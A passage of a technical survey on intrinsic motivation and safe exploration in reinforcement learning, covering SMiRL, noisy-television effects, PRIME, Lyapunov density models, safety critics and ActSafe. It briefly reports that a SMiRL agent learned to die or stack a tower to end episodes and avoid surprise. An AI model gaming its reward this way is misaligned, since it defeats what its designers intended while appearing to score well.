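A designer who wants to reward familiarity needs to know whether these replies preserve that reward or replace it. Suppose the robot has spent 90 steps in a closet, one of ten cells. The density model fitted to its visits gives the closet a probability of 0.91, so the robot loses 0.09 points for another step there. If a fixed model instead gives the closet 1% and the charger 50%, the robot loses 4.6 points for a step in the closet and 0.7 for a step at the charger, so it has a reason to leave. But time spent in the closet no longer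 makes it more attractive. The designer chose those percentages, and an ordinary task reward that is 3.9 points higher at the charger would give the same incentive.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, worked with a simulated agent and attributed the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a robot in the closet has a deliberately inaccurate model that predicts it is at the charger, it can correct the error by driving there, so the false prediction works as a goal.

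A goal gets the robot out of the closet but doesn't make it explore. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, treat leaving and exploring as separate questions, and the robot's model explains only why it leaves. A robot that expects to be at its usual charger has no reason to look for a nearer one.

The curiosity reply gives the robot a reason to explore, but only through the information term, which Seth and colleagues say arises naturally from the mathematics of expected free energy. A reward of ln p for each state has no such term, and planning further ahead doesn't create one. In a static world, the robot at home already has the lowest total surprise available over any number of steps. The reply can apply to a plain familiarity reward only where the surroundings change by themselves, so that staying put is surprising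 too.

### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMIRL*, built an agent for such surroundings. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with a log that contains only its starting state.
2. The policy chooses an action based on the current state, the parameters θ of a density model, and the number of steps so far.
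3. The agent enters a new state and receives a reward of ln p for it, where p is the probability under the density model before the update.
4. The agent adds the state to its log and refits θ.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy, and the next episode starts with a fresh log.

The reward for a state depends on the log, so it can't be predicted from the state alone. The second step therefore adds θ and the step count to the policy's input (the *augmented state*), which makes the reward a fixed function of that input. It also lets the policy learn that an unfamiliar step now can make later steps more familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changing weather. Building a shelter brings the robot into new states at first, but the inside of the shelter is more predictable than the weather.

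Starting each episode with a fresh log limits how strong a habit can become. Each tenfold increase in the time the robot spent at home added about 7 points to the task reward needed to draw it three cells away. Resetting the log returns the required reward to its starting level each episode, while the policy keeps what it has learned. A robot working in a building has no such resets, and Berseth and colleagues leave surprise minimisation across episodes, or over a single very long one, to future research.

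### What SMiRL learned in unstable worlds

In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving and the pile grows unless the player clears rows. Berseth and colleagues used a small board of 40 squares and modelled each square separately. If a square has been full in 10% of past frames, it contributes −0.11 to the reward when empty and −2.3 when full. Clearing rows keeps most squares in their usual empty state. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing.

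An agent trained with the same reward learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios of the shooting game VizDoom. A simulated humanoid robot fell less often with this reward, and learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to hop forward on a moving treadmill, and to stay on a pedestal while objects struck it. Agents that sought novelty did badly. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

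In these tests, falling and losing lead to unusual states, so the familiar states are mostly the safe ones. Adding the SMiRL reward to a task reward also sped up a humanoid's learning to walk and reduced its falls. It learned faster still when the researchers first filled the log with states from eight recordings of walking. In another test, they put a picture of a desired Tetris board in the log, and the agent reproduced the pattern. A log filled in advance acts as a goal, much like the fixed model in Friston's reply.

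The reward was meant to favour stability, but the agent also learned to avoid surprise by ending the episode. In VizDoom, it learned to die as soon as possible and so return to a similar starting state. In Tetris, it quickly stacked pieces in a single tower. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues had to make the VizDoom player invulnerable during training and let Tetris episodes continue after a loss. With fixed-length episodes, the humanoid still learned to avoid falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, but training on the treadmill became difficult.

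### Predicting where a familiarity reward will work

Berseth and colleagues proposed a test of whether a world is unstable enough for SMiRL. They compared the state entropy of SMiRL, an agent that acts at random, and RND (random network distillation), an agent that seeks novelty. RND trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights. The agent's reward is the imitation error, which is high for unfamiliar inputs.

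In a static world, random moves should produce only a little more entropy than SMiRL, while novelty-seeking produces much more. In an unstable world, random moves produce nearly as much entropy as novelty-seeking, and only SMiRL produces much less. If we subtract the entropy of random moves from that of each method and add the two results, the sum should therefore be negative where SMiRL is useful. The table shows seven of the nine games measured.

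| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (VizDoom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The two games in which SMiRL had already succeeded have clearly negative sums. In Assault, one of the Atari games, the agent hid on the left of the screen but shot ships well. The sizes of the sums are hard to compare between games because each game represents its states differently. Using the test as a forecast also takes a lot of computation, since a designer must train both agents before calculating the sum.

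### A safe room that SMiRL could not find

In a simulated haunted house, enemies chase the agent. They cannot enter a room on the far side of the map, but the doors on the way change position each episode. Going to the room exposes the agent to more surprise at first and much less afterwards, so a policy that minimises surprise over the whole episode should go there.

SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the room, but it did reach it when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited locations. The resulting policy searched for the doors, accepting high surprise early in the episode in return for low surprise later. This partly supports the argument of Seth and colleagues, because minimising long-run surprise did favour a search. But the search was worthwhile only because enemies made the starting area unpredictable, and the agent learned to search only with the help of a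 separate reward for novelty.

The treadmill gave a similar result. SMiRL alone didn't find a good walking gait, and adding a novelty bonus helped the agent stay on longer. The bonus made no difference in the cliff and pedestal tasks, where SMiRL had already found good policies. Rewarding novelty over all of training can therefore work together with rewarding familiarity within an episode.

### Standing still in a maze and catching butterflies

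Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested two agents with the same learning algorithm but opposite rewards in each of two worlds. One agent received ln p, as in SMiRL, and the other received −ln p. The first world was a static maze with a goal cell. In the second, butterflies moved at random until the agent caught them. Neither agent received a reward for reaching the goal or catching a butterfly.

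In the maze, the surprise-minimising agent learned to stand in one place, while the surprise-maximising agent explored and reached the goal. In the butterfly simulation, the maximising agent left the butterflies flying, but the minimising agent caught them because each catch removed a source of change.

Lack of data probably doesn't explain the minimising agent's failure in the maze. The smaller maze had only 100 cells, and the agent made about half a million random moves in the first million of its ten million training steps, as the share of random moves fell gradually from 100% to 1%. The agent stood still because its reward favoured standing still, whereas SMiRL in the haunted house had a reason to leave but hadn't discovered it. More random exploration could therefore help in the haunted house but not in the maze.

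### A bandit that chooses the direction

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. Before each episode, a *bandit algorithm* (a rule for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value) decides whether the agent will minimise or maximise surprise. After the episode, the bandit receives the feedback

f = |H − H_random| / |H_random|,

where H is the entropy of the density model fitted to the episode and H_random is the average for an agent that moves at random. The reasoning is that a random agent controls nothing, so a large difference in either direction is a sign of control. If random moves gave an entropy of 20, minimising gave 18 and maximising gave 50, the feedback would be 0.1 and 1.5, and the bandit would come to favour maximising.

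The bandit adds a bonus to each option's average feedback and picks the option with the higher total. An option's bonus shrinks each time the bandit uses it and slowly grows while it is neglected, so the bandit never abandons an option for good, unlike the robot with two routes, which abandoned one after a bad trip. The policy's input includes the current choice, so a single network learns both behaviours.

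The bandit chose maximising in the maze and minimising in Tetris, and did well at both. On a 32-by-32 map with butterflies, it chose minimising and caught more than half of them. On a 10-by-10 map, it chose maximising and avoided them. Random moves catch most butterflies on the small map, so catching them hardly distinguishes an agent from a random one. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies on the large map, the bandit again chose maximising and avoided them at high densities, and it switched between the two objectives at middling densities. The bandit's feedback measures how much the agent changes its entropy, which may have little to do with what the designer wants.

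They also tried MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games that they hadn't designed with entropy in mind. The bandit consistently picked the direction in which the agent could change entropy more. In Freeway and Breakout, the resulting agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's own score. Entropy was a poor guide in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, where an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one. In the original Freeway, which shows the agent only the screen image, the adaptive agent solved the game more often than the maximising agent did, and the minimising agent scored nothing.

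None of these tests included a hazard that the agent had to avoid while learning. An office floor with a staircase is mostly static, like the maze, so the bandit would probably choose to maximise surprise there. That would give the robot an incentive to try the stairs.

### The noisy-television problem

Rewards for novelty can also fail. If the robot finds a television that shows random static, every picture is new, but none helps to predict the next. The robot keeps receiving a reward for surprise as long as it watches. This is the *noisy-television problem*. The agent that left the butterflies flying shows a mild form of it, because their random movement surprised the agent without any effort on its part.

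The dark room and the noisy television have a common cause. Expected surprise about what happens next is the sum of what the agent can learn from the outcome and noise that learning can't remove. In an invented example, a robot has three possible actions. One is to go through a door that always leads to the same one of two rooms, but the robot doesn't yet know which.

| Option | Expected surprise | Part it can learn | Part that is noise |
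|---|---|---|---|
| Face a blank wall | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| Watch a screen that turns black or white at random | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |

In a room with a wall, a door and a screen that stays unpredictable, a robot that minimises surprise faces the wall. A robot that maximises surprise has no preference between the door and the screen at first, but once it has opened the door, only the screen still surprises it, so it keeps watching the screen. Rewarding only the surprise that learning can reduce would send the robot through the door.

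### Rewards that produce learning

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, examined when the best policy under an intrinsic reward is also the one that learns most. By their definition, one policy explores at least as well as another if the first policy's records are enough to simulate the records the second would have collected, as accurately as desired given enough time. This must hold in every world the agent considers possible.

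In the main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, at a moment the agent can't predict, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. In inspection mode, a display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display keeps showing random colours, along with digits that respond to the agent's buttons, but gives no information about the alarm. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

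An agent that inspects can simulate the display's output later because it knows the rule that produces it. An agent that plays can't simulate the inspection result, because the alarm may still ring however long it has been silent. Any way of guessing the result is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Several well-known rewards nevertheless favour play. A reward for surprise gives an average of 2 bits for the first observation in either mode, then 1 bit every other step for the active display and nothing for the blank one. A reward for rarely seen observations favours play over any period of 64 steps or more, because the display keeps producing a variety of symbols. A reward for *empowerment*, the influence that the agent's actions have on what it observes, also favours play, because the display responds to the buttons. In a separate example with three states, a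 reward for state entropy sends the agent to an uninformative random state and keeps it there.

Reversing the sign of the surprise reward would make the agent inspect, but only because the informative mode is the quiet one. If the display went blank in play mode and stayed active after an inspection, the reversed reward would favour play.

Rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs do better, although the way they measure change matters. Suppose there are four unknown bits. One policy reveals all four at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The total rewards, without discounting, are:

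| Reward for a change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute measure gives a larger total reward for learning less, because several small changes add up to more than one large one. In the alarm example, all three rewards favour inspection at every discount factor below 1.

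Viteri and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability, any policy that explores strictly better receives a strictly higher undiscounted total of either information gain or squared change. This guarantee fails in the alarm example, which has infinitely many worlds, one for each possible delay. Every policy there ends up with the same 2 bits of information gain, because an agent that waits forever hears every alarm that rings.

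The proofs concern the best possible policy under each reward, which a training run may not find. They also don't account for harm. A robot that doesn't know what lies beyond the edge of the stairs would gain information by driving over it, so an information reward needs a separate safety measure.

### One reward that seeks information and then avoids noise

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, combined curiosity with a preference for predictable states, without a bandit to switch between them. Their reward, PRIME, is the expected information gain minus λ times the expected noise. If λ is 0.5, opening the door in the invented example scores 1, facing the wall scores 0 and watching the screen scores −0.5. Once the robot has opened the door, the door also scores 0 and the other scores stay the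 same. The robot explores first and then avoids noise, although it is never rewarded for familiarity itself.

Calculating information gain exactly is usually impractical, so PRIME approximates it with a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same situation. PRIME reduces or removes the noise penalty where the next few steps are likely to reveal something new. It also keeps the reward definition fixed for a period at a time, so that the learning algorithm doesn't have to optimize a reward that keeps changing.

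Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on 10-by-10 versions of the butterfly and maze worlds and ran each method 15 times. The Disagreement agent in the table receives a reward when several learned models make different predictions. The maze column gives the highest success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over the runs.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak success rate in the maze |
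|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in the maze again, and PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds with the same settings. RND, a plain novelty reward, did too, catching slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but doing better in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar think RND succeeded because noise varies little across these worlds, which makes prediction error a good guide to what the agent can still learn. They haven't yet compared PRIME with the bandit.

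The butterfly result is also weak evidence for the noise-avoiding phase. PRIME's visit counts treat a position as new whenever the number of remaining butterflies changes, so catching one gives the agent a new set of situations to visit. Furutanpey and Dustdar identify this as the main source of novelty. The agent seems to have caught butterflies because it was seeking novelty, and it might have behaved differently if the counts had left out the number of butterflies.

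Success in the maze didn't last under any of the rewards that ignored the task. By the end of training, the PRIME agent reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. This fits the theory, because an agent that has learned the maze gains no more information by going to the exit. The agent rewarded for reaching the exit still reached it every time at the end of 14 of its 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest using PRIME to prepare an agent for a task, starting from the point in training where it performed best, or as a bonus that fades while a task reward takes over.

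## Simulations in which unfamiliar or risky states are penalised or forbidden

A robot rewarded for gathering information can fall down the stairs, so it also needs a safeguard, such as a limit on how unfamiliar a move can be or a learned estimate of the harm a move might cause. In simulation, both safeguards prevent accidents, but either can stop the robot from learning if the designer sets it too strictly.

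### Familiar moves that lead somewhere unfamiliar

Forbidding any move whose density is too low is a simple way to keep a robot near its past data, but it checks only one step at a time. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, illustrates this with a drone flying straight towards a tree. The next position is free at each moment, so the drone carries on until it is too close to turn. Its last few positions before the crash are safe in themselves but "irrecoverable".

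Familiar moves can trap a robot in unfamiliar territory in the same way. In an invented example, a robot at a junction can enter a hallway, where it can wait indefinitely, or roll onto a ramp that leads to a basement and is too steep to stop on. The log has many entries for the ramp but few for the basement, because operators used to stop recording there.

| Move | Surprise of the move itself | Highest surprise the robot must accept, now or later |
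|---|---|---|
| Enter the hallway | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Wait in the hallway | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Roll onto the ramp | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| Roll into the basement | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Wait in the basement | 10 bits | 10 bits |

With a limit of 5 bits on each single move, the robot can move onto the ramp, but it then has no permitted move left. Applying the same limit to the last column keeps the robot off the ramp.

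Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, developed a way to calculate that last column. Their function G(s, a) is the highest surprise the robot will meet if it takes action a in state s and then chooses every later action to keep this maximum as low as possible. The calculation starts by setting G to the surprise of each move, −log P(s, a). It then repeats the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)},

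where s′ is the state that the move leads to. Each round looks one step further ahead. In the example, the first round raises the ramp from 2 bits to 10 and leaves the hallway at 3.

If a move's G is within the limit, the robot is guaranteed to always have a next move that keeps it within the limit, so it only has to check G at each step. The proof assumes that G is exact and that each action has only one possible outcome. In practice, Kang and colleagues approximate both the density and G with neural networks, which weakens the guarantee. Discounting the future weakens it further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 5 bits guarantees only that the robot will be within 13.7 bits after 100 steps, even if the networks make no errors.

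Kang and colleagues prove that checking the density of several planned moves doesn't solve the problem. In their example, a robot on a line gains a point for each step right and loses one for each step left. Suppose the planner looks ten steps ahead, and the data come from a player who walked ten steps in either direction. The player always stood still at the left end, but tried many different actions at the right end, each only rarely. The planner heads right because the next ten moves are all familiar, and it ends up at the right end, where no action is familiar.

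A limit on G sends the robot left instead. It loses ten points on the way and then stands still at the left end forever. Kang and colleagues use the example to show that G keeps the robot near its data. But nothing in the data indicates that the right end is dangerous, so the robot gives up its reward solely to avoid unfamiliar actions.

### From falling over to standing still

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopper to target positions, landing a lunar lander on its pad, and keeping a patient's glucose near a set level. The controller for each task planned with a learned model of the dynamics. Kang and colleagues compared a limit on G with a limit on the density of each planned step, a limit on the disagreement between several learned models, and no limit. With each limit set at its best threshold, the limit on G performed best in all three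 tasks.

With a very loose threshold, the hopper fell over because the planner relied on predictions that were wrong in unfamiliar states. With a moderate threshold, it hopped to the target. With a very strict threshold, it stood still, so it rarely failed and earned little reward. A designer who looked only at the failure rate would have no reason to loosen the strict threshold.

How much room a limit leaves the controller also depends on how the data were produced. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that spirals outwards unless corrected. Data from random pushes centred on zero left only a tiny region where the controller could stay at high density, because the most familiar actions were too weak to hold the system in place. Data from a noisy controller that stabilised the system left most of the high-density region usable.

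### Refitting the limit while the robot learns

All these experiments used a fixed dataset. A robot that keeps learning adds to its data, and refitting the density model to the larger dataset can shrink the permitted region, because a state's density depends on its share of the total data and can fall as the robot collects data elsewhere.

Suppose the robot's first 100 records include one of the landing at the top of the stairs, and the designer forbids any state with a density below 0.005. The landing's density is 0.01, so the robot may go there. If it then makes 101 records elsewhere, the landing's density falls to 1/201, just under the limit. The robot has learned nothing new about the landing but can no longer visit it. Calculating G doesn't help, because G is never lower than the surprise of the move itself.

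A limit on the number of records instead of their share would stop the region from shrinking. Enlarging the region would still require an assumption, such as the maximum slope used to certify a safe set.

### A critic that overestimates danger

A safety critic estimates harm directly, so in principle it can allow an unfamiliar action if the estimated risk is low. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, using no information about danger except a signal when the robot fails. Estimates for rarely tried actions could be far too low, so the training adds a term that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data.

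For a single state, if the critic can fit its training objective exactly, the resulting estimate is

fitted risk + α(π/β − 1).

Here π is the probability of the action under the current policy, β is its share of the recorded actions in that state, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.01, the fitted risk is 2%, and the policy now chooses the action half the time. The estimate stays at 2% if the action makes up half the records, but rises to 11% if it makes up only 5%. The correction therefore penalises unfamiliar actions. The added risk disappears only once the robot has tried the action often enough, so blocking the action leaves the estimate too high.

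Before each move, the robot draws an action from its policy and carries it out if the estimated risk is below a threshold ε. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no draw passes it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the failure probability per episode that the designer accepts. With γ at 0.99, χ at 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, ε is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate rises above 3%, ε becomes negative, and no valid probability can pass. The robot then takes the lowest-risk draw on every step until it fails less often.

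### The price of a stricter threshold

Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved upper limits on both the failure probability and the reward lost through caution. The limit on lost reward shrinks as training continues, but the safety constraint adds a term proportional to

K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)²,

where δ limits the KL divergence between successive policies. A stricter (smaller) χ makes K larger, which means slower learning. The formula gives little idea of how much slower, though. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, lowering χ from 10% to zero raises the limit on K from 5,601.2 to 5,601.3. The extra term also contains the weight that training puts on the constraint, so most of any real slowdown probably comes through that weight.

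They ran five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car had to cross mazes with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or, in another task, without pushing it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The comparison included:

- an ordinary learning algorithm with no constraint;
- the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 points for each failure;
- constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established method that limits expected cost;
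- a safety critic that uses the disagreement between several networks in place of the conservative correction.

With χ at 3%, the conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of every other method, including the unconstrained algorithm. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues tightened χ, failures became rarer and reward rose more slowly in training, as the theory predicts.

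Quite a few failures still occurred with χ at zero, mainly early in training, before the critic became accurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. A critic that starts without data needs examples of failure to learn to recognise it. The walking robot also had an advantage, because its policy started as a controller already trained to keep it standing.

### False alarms beside the lava

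The walking robot earned reward for speed, so it could learn from small improvements. If the only reward is at the end of a long route, a critic that blocks safe moves can keep the robot from ever receiving it. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) demonstrates this in three small grid worlds crossed by streams of lava. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Entering lava ends the episode, and only the goal in the far corner gives a reward.

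They tested an existing critic, which Karimpanal and colleagues had built from the solutions to related tasks. The critic gives each action a value and marks an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state. Unless all the values are equal, at least one action is below average, even in an empty room. If turning left and turning right are each worth 0.50 and moving forward is worth 0.49, the critic marks moving forward as unsafe. The filter replaced marked actions 95% of the time. An agent that proposed moving forward on every step in such a cell would move forward on one step in 20, on average, and turn on the others.

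The agent with this filter entered lava less often than any other agent, but it stayed around its starting point and earned zero reward. Ordinary agents without a filter reached the goal but entered lava far more often. Each entry ended the episode, so their reward fell as the number of streams increased.

Doan and colleagues added a second check, which compares the current state with unsafe states the agent has already encountered. A neural network, trained to place safe and unsafe states far apart, converts each image into 50 numbers. If the current state is close enough to the remembered unsafe ones, the critic checks the proposed action. Otherwise the agent takes that action unchecked. This agent solved the tasks and earned the most reward in two of the three worlds, although its results varied widely between runs. It entered lava more often than the agent that stayed near the start,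 but much less often than the agents without a filter.

The first filter failed because of its rule for marking actions. Unfamiliar surroundings don't explain the failure, since two of the four tasks used to build the filter's critic were among the test worlds. The result is therefore strong evidence that false alarms can stop learning, but weaker evidence about critics that estimate an actual probability of harm. Each agent also had only three training runs.

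Other methods vary how cautious they are. *UNIQ*, which learns from fixed data, is less conservative where data are plentiful and more conservative at the edge of the data. That suits a controller that will never collect more, but the method would be most cautious in the states that a robot still exploring needs to visit. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes a filter that adjusts its criteria for taking over based on its past errors in predicting safety. This feedback probably reveals missed dangers more easily than false alarms, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

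### Exploration paralysis

A robot can also hold itself back, without a separate filter, if its planner charges too much for uncertainty. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, calls the result *exploration paralysis*. The robot stays in the area it has mapped and keeps finding reasons to adjust its position or plan again, while its need to explore grows. Howard diagnoses this when three things occur together over a period of time:

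- the robot almost never visits the frontier between mapped and unmapped cells;
- its drive to explore, such as hunger or a low battery, is rising;
- it continues to replan often.

Howard's illustration is a seven-by-four grid with food in the unmapped part and an uncertainty penalty set slightly too high. Some invented numbers can illustrate how staying becomes the better-scoring option. Suppose the robot plans five steps ahead and loses 1 point per step, whether it moves or mills about. Staying scores −5. Crossing the frontier takes it through three unmapped cells and gives it a 25% chance of finding food worth 20 points, an average gain of 5. With a penalty of 1 point per unmapped cell, crossing scores an average of −5 − 3 + 5 = −3, so the robot goes. With a penalty of 2 points, crossing scores −6, so the robot stays.

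Hunger can get the robot to cross if it makes food more valuable to the planner. When the food is worth 30 points, the average gain is 7.5 and crossing subtracts only 3.5. But if the robot plans only three steps ahead and can't reach the food in three steps, the planner doesn't count the food's value, and the robot will stay where it is however hungry it gets.

Howard recommends a reward for gaining information, better calibrated uncertainty costs, and a rule that commits the robot to a step across the frontier. He describes this kind of rule in more detail for a robot that keeps switching between two nearly equal routes. The robot sticks with its first choice for a fixed number of steps, and changes only if another plan is better by a set margin or the predicted risk becomes too high. At the frontier, such a rule would stop a robot from turning back each time it replans. It wouldn't help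 a robot that never chooses to cross, so the uncertainty costs have to change first.

Howard acknowledges that hesitation is reasonable if the unmapped area may be dangerous, but his three signs can't distinguish reasonable hesitation from paralysis. A hungry robot whose only way out is a staircase would show all three.

### How a safety filter can hide lost exploration

Like Howard's robot, a robot with a safety filter can look busy in the training statistics while it learns nothing new. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, whose own method avoids such filters, warn in *ActSafe* (2024) that filters keep the robot safe but "can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration".

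Suppose the policy at the landing proposes each of four moves with equal probability, and the filter replaces three of them with the fourth, a retreat to the corridor. The robot then retreats every time, so the entropy of its executed actions is zero, even though the policy entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four moves. A designer who monitors only the policy will not notice that the robot has stopped exploring from the landing.

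If the designer logs only the executed actions, they can see that the robot always retreats, but not whether the policy has learned to retreat or the filter is overriding it. A stronger exploration bonus might help if the policy has learned to retreat. If the filter is overriding the policy, a bonus would only produce more blocked proposals, and the designer needs to examine the filter.

The log should therefore record the proposed action, the executed action, the estimated risk and the threshold at every step. Counting interventions by location can reveal places where the filter blocks nearly every action. In a simulator, researchers can also restore the state and carry out the blocked action in a copy of the environment. The share of blocked actions that turn out to be harmless directly measures false alarms.

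*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a filter that changes each unsafe action as little as possible, and a training term that teaches the policy to need fewer corrections. If the total number of interventions falls under this scheme, the policy may have become safer, or it may have stopped proposing any action the critic is unsure about. Telling these cases apart also requires a record of where the robot went.

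The learning algorithm also needs accurate records. Suppose the robot proposes a step towards the stairs and a retreat replaces it. If the algorithm stores the proposed step with the harmless result of the retreat, it will learn that stepping towards the stairs is harmless. Bharadhwaj and colleagues store the action the robot executed.

### ActSafe: seek uncertainty, but assume the worst about harm

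ActSafe learns a model of how the world responds to actions, along with a measure of how uncertain the model is. It gives preference to policies with uncertain outcomes when gathering information, but uses the worst outcome still plausible under the model when checking safety.

The table gives an invented example with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The cautious estimate adds twice the uncertainty to the predicted cost.

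| Policy | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the base | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Explore the side rooms | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Explore the stairwell | 12 | 10 | 32 |

A robot that prefers familiar outcomes stays near the base, while one that seeks uncertainty without a safety check explores the stairwell, where the cost could exceed the limit of 25. ActSafe explores the side rooms, the most uncertain option whose worst-case cost is within the limit. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which may bring the stairwell's worst-case cost estimate below the limit. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops seeking information and maximises the task reward under the same safety check.

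As and colleagues proved that an idealised version stays within the cost limit in every episode, with high probability, and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, random noise of a known kind, and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. The number of episodes it requires grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. The practical version replaces the exact worst case with a penalty on uncertainty, as in the table, so the proof does not apply to it.

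In the experiments closest to the theory, ActSafe used Gaussian processes to learn to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke the safety limits, and so did OPAX, an algorithm that explores uncertain states without a safety check. ActSafe's final reward was lower than either of theirs because of its caution.

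A second set of experiments used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The robot learned from camera images over 5 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 for each 1,000-step episode. ActSafe had far lower costs than CPO and two more recent methods, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

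### Searching for information when reward is rare

The filtered agent had failed in the lava worlds because rewards were sparse. As and colleagues changed the three Safety Gym tasks so that the robot received little or no guidance until it was close to its target. ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only the task reward, but it exceeded the cost limit once, in the goal-reaching task.

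Another test of ActSafe used a pole-and-cart task that gave a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. Random actions and pure reward-seeking didn't produce a useful policy. ActSafe and a method that added a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward both did, but ActSafe performed better.

The safety limit may have helped here. After a million steps of exploration, OPAX hadn't learned the dynamics well enough to solve the task. It needed 1.25 million, because it spent part of its time in regions ActSafe wasn't allowed to enter. The reward was in the permitted region, so staying inside it saved steps. If the reward had been outside, the limit would have kept the robot from finding it.

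### What the safety records leave out

The safety records from these simulations are hard to compare, because the methods started with different amounts of information about danger.

| Method | What it had before the test |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov density model | A fixed set of recorded transitions |
| Conservative safety critic | No failure data, but a standing controller in the walking task |
| Filter in the lava worlds | Solutions to four related grid tasks |
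| ActSafe with camera images | 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty |

ActSafe's free period is only 4% of its training, but that is 200 episodes. As and colleagues compare this period to collecting data under supervision, and they gave the other methods the same period. On a physical robot, someone would have to make those 200 episodes safe by other means.

Safety Gym also limits only the total cost of an episode, so a robot can incur a cost of 25 in every episode and still count as safe. Rare failures are difficult to rule out. A robot that completes 50 independent episodes without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 5.8% per episode, at 95% confidence.

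In the closest test to a real deployment, As and colleagues trained a robot in a simulator for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor gearing and the floor's damping. Without the cautious cost estimate and an optimiser designed to respect the limit, the robot didn't always stay safe after the change. Caution sometimes reduced its reward. But the changed environment was still simulated, and the researchers knew which two properties they had changed.

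## Tests on physical machines

When a robot learns on real hardware, its mistakes lead to repairs and lost time. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) warn that even random exploration noise can cause jerky motions that damage gearboxes and motors. One simple protection is to hand-code limits on the robot's actions. For an arm that works over a bin, for example, the software can reject any movement outside the space above the bin. Such limits make it practical to train a real robot, but hardware experiments show that they can also make learning stop early.

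### A walking robot that stopped getting faster

In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, to walk as fast as possible. All the learning in their main experiment took place on the robot. Each fall interrupted training for 5 to 10 seconds, or 100 to 200 steps, and risked damaging the robot.

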